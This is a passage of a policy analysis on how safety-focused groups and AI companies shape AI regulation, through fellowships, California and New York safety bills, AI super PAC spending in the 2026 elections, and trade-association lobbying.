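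Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held a range of views. This answers the charge that Horizon instructs its fellows, but is a weaker answer to the concern about selection, because people who apply for an AI fellowship paid for by a safety-minded funder may be more worried about these risks than average, even without screening.

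Supporters can also point out that industry has backed similar placements. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that placed AI fellows in Senate offices. Both schemes resemble the lobbying that Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a lobbyist's free help lets an overstretched office do more on an issue. Unlike a lobbyist, though, a fellow works inside the office and can see which ideas staff reject before anyone drafts a bill.

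Neither scheme has produced evidence that it changed a law. A researcher could compare offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one. If both groups introduced three AI safety bills in the two years before the placements, and afterwards the offices with fellows introduced nine and the others seven, the fellows would account for at most two of the six extra bills.

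RAND's work on President Biden's executive order on AI is the clearest federal example of a funded think tank gaining access for safety proposals. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that its staff had helped with the order. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, much as RAND researchers had recommended. Officials might have included this duty anyway, since several companies had already promised to share test results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and Congress has not replaced the duty with a law.

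### California's two bills and New York's

State bills have given safety-focused groups a more formal role. Three organisations sponsored Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in California in 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

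OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

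Newsom asked three experts that month to advise him on frontier AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the panel's appointment was not a victory for the bill's supporters. But safety researchers did review the draft report. The reviewers included Bengio, Anderljung and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, along with Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of forecasts of AI catastrophe. The report by Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but it called whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation key tools for transparency and favoured a system for reporting incidents.

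Four of the thirteen experts who drafted the EU Code also helped write or review the California report. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer, Anka Reuel belonged to the writing group, and Bengio and Anderljung were reviewers. Similar recommendations in the two texts are therefore less independent than they appear. The overlap also suggests that a few respected researchers can bring safety-focused ideas to several governments without a lobbying firm.

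Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the panel's work, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored his first bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, while Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, had paid for advertisements against the RAISE Act.

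| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required from large developers | Required from large developers |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No, though the legislature's version had one |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Not required | Not required |
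| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 kept the duties to publish and report but dropped the provisions that could stop a release. Industry does not account for the whole difference, since Newsom's panel, which included academics with no obvious stake in the outcome, also put transparency first. But SB 53's supporters had wanted outside audits, and earlier versions of the bill included them.

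SB 1047 failed, but it may have helped its successor. After legislators had argued for months about shutdown switches and audits, a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans may have looked moderate by comparison, as mandatory testing does when a pause is also under discussion. Interviews with members who voted against the first bill and for the second could test this explanation. If they mention the expert report or the narrower duties but never the comparison with SB 1047, the explanation is probably wrong.

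### Money in the 2026 elections

The RAISE Act also made Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who helped write it, a target. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him in the Democratic primary. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded its parent nonprofit,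 Public First Action. Both networks have separate arms for each party. Both also include a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, the newsletter that runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, at most a quarter, and gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

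The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway. If it had planned to spend $50 million on education, Anthropic's $40 million would free $40 million from other donors for other uses, including elections within the legal limits. If it had planned to spend only $10 million, the gifts would free $10 million, and the other $30 million would pay for education that would not otherwise have happened. Outsiders do not know the nonprofit's original plans, so they cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

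In the early contests, groups that wanted more regulation outspent their opponents. By June they had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from groups like Leading the Future, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026). In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated from filings up to 3 November that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle.

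Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores in New York's 12th district. Other counts differ slightly. Stan reports more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him, while the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million for him because it includes a third group.

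| Contest | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
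| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

The general election results come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. They are a poor measure of either network's influence. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy. Local anger over data centres also played a part. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night.

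Even the Bores result is ambiguous. He lost, so Leading the Future could present the race as a warning to other legislators who sponsor AI safety bills. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will probably send a supporter of regulation to Congress anyway. Bores told Pluribus News that the race had shown AI to be at the forefront of politics, the Arizona Capitol Times reported. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising and twice as much in support.

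Spending in safe seats may affect access more than spending in close ones. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Leading the Future spent most of its last $10 million or so in safe seats, where the money cannot change who wins. White interprets this spending as a way to buy or reward loyalty, and the theory that lobbyists mainly help their allies would predict much the same. A researcher could test this by checking whether the winners in those seats meet each network's donors more often in 2027 than before. But members of Congress do not have to publish most of their meetings, so the comparison would depend on voluntary calendars and interviews.

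It may be too early to tell whether AI money in politics is working, though Sam Altman said in October that it clearly was not. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and Congress has yet to decide whether to override state AI laws, the network's main goal.

### Whether safety claims can weaken oversight

Safety-focused groups often ask developers to do more safety research and testing. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which Tran and colleagues cite, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use such work in two ways to influence the law in their own favour.

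A company can use a protective technology to avoid an existing law. For example, it might train a model on data that never leaves users' phones, or on artificial records that resemble real ones. It can then argue that privacy law does not apply, because it has not collected anyone's personal data. Users may still be worse off if the model reveals things about them.

A company can also use safety work to change what regulators pay attention to. It develops tests for its models, publishes the results and helps to write guidance on good practice. Officials who lack their own methods start to use the company's. Oversight then moves towards voluntary standards that the industry largely controls. This can happen even if the tests are good and their designers are sincere, so it is hard to detect by examining people's intentions.

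SB 53 gives the argument some support. Each large developer must follow its published safety framework, but it writes most of that framework itself, so the law is better at enforcing commitments than at requiring strong ones. A company that promises outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips it once, while a company that says it only uses its own staff complies as far as outside testing is concerned.

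The strongest reply to the claim that safety-focused groups promote self-regulation is that a binding safety law needs the same tests as voluntary commitments. A regulator cannot enforce a ban on releasing dangerous models without a way to measure the danger, and before 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies had one. Safety-focused groups also tried to turn voluntary practices into legal duties, which is hard to see as a campaign for self-regulation. The sponsors of SB 1047 asked for outside audits and a ban on risky releases, and large developers and their associations fought the bill. Even the weaker SB 53 lets the state fine a company for ignoring commitments that it could previously have abandoned without penalty.

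Both arguments depend on what governments would have done without the companies' safety work. The tests and voluntary standards were an obstacle if governments would otherwise have written stricter laws, but an improvement if they would have done nothing. Inaction looks more likely in Washington, where Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. The critique is stronger in the EU, which already had a binding law, particularly for rights-focused groups. Once the Code's drafters had defined systemic risk around weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, it was easier to treat discrimination as optional. As far as the published accounts show, safety-focused groups did not ask for that, but their vocabulary may have contributed to it.

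Yew and Judge want officials to examine the business incentives behind protective technologies and to develop the expertise to judge whether they work. Dickinson argues for relying on existing law, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture. Citing the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, he attributes that risk in AI to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies' superior knowledge. If Yew and Judge are right that companies can steer regulation through voluntary standards, holding back new rules would give companies more time to do so.

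### Companies that support safety rules and pay their opponents

Some companies support safety measures while an association they fund opposes them. Google and Amazon signed the Code of Practice, but both belong to CCIA, whose European branch complained when the Code was published that it placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. OpenAI also signed, while its president became one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave money to Public First Action, but it also donates to ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation had criticised SB 1047.

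The ITIF case is the weakest of these. A general donation does not mean that Anthropic agrees with everything ITIF publishes, and the company may have started donating after the criticism appeared. Association dues are a closer connection because members pay the association to speak for them.

A company's trade association dues can cancel out its own lobbying. Suppose a company spends $300,000 a year lobbying for a safety bill and pays $1 million in dues to an association that spends 40% of its budget opposing the bill. The company has then spent $400,000 against the bill, more than it spent for it, although every statement it made under its own name supported the bill. An outsider could not do this calculation for a real company from the disclosures described earlier.

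Companies have ordinary reasons to stay in a trade association, since it also works on taxes, copyright and export rules, and a member that resigns loses its say on all of them. A safety-minded member might also do some good by staying. Where an association takes only positions that every member accepts, one determined supporter of testing can keep it silent on a testing bill. Outsiders would find this silence hard to notice, so critics may underestimate how often it happens. But companies that claim to be a moderating influence could easily provide evidence by publishing the positions they opposed.

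The most useful sign is what a company does when its association attacks a rule it supports. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while Chamber of Progress and other groups were lobbying against the bill, so Californian legislators could see that the industry was divided. In July 2026 Anthropic went further and said that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such rules might burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more, but they would also give a regulator power over Anthropic's own releases, which is more than it would need to ask for if it only wanted to look responsible.

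### Gains and losses by channel

| Channel | Access | Content | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert seats on the EU Code | Gain for safety researchers | Partial gain: outside evaluation and severe risks stayed in | List of chairs; successive drafts |
| EU Code workshops and plenaries | Loss relative to developers, for safety and rights groups alike | Loss for rights groups on discrimination; mixed for safety groups | Insider interviews; leaked lobbying papers |
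| Fellowships in Congress and agencies | Gain | Unclear | Press reports; no comparison with offices that lacked fellows |
| Think tank advice on the 2023 executive order | Gain | Gain, lost in January 2025 | Press reports; text of the order |
| State bills in California and New York | Gain: safety groups sponsored both California bills | Gain on reporting and published plans; loss on audits and release bans | Bill texts; public endorsements and opposition |
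| Election spending | Unclear | Unclear: most results have better explanations | Campaign finance filings; election results |
| Companies' own safety tests and standards | Unclear | Unclear: it depends on what governments would otherwise have done | Yew and Judge's argument; text of SB 53 |
| Trade associations | Loss: safety-minded members seldom speak through them | Probable loss, partly offset when members dissent publicly | Associations' statements; companies' endorsements |
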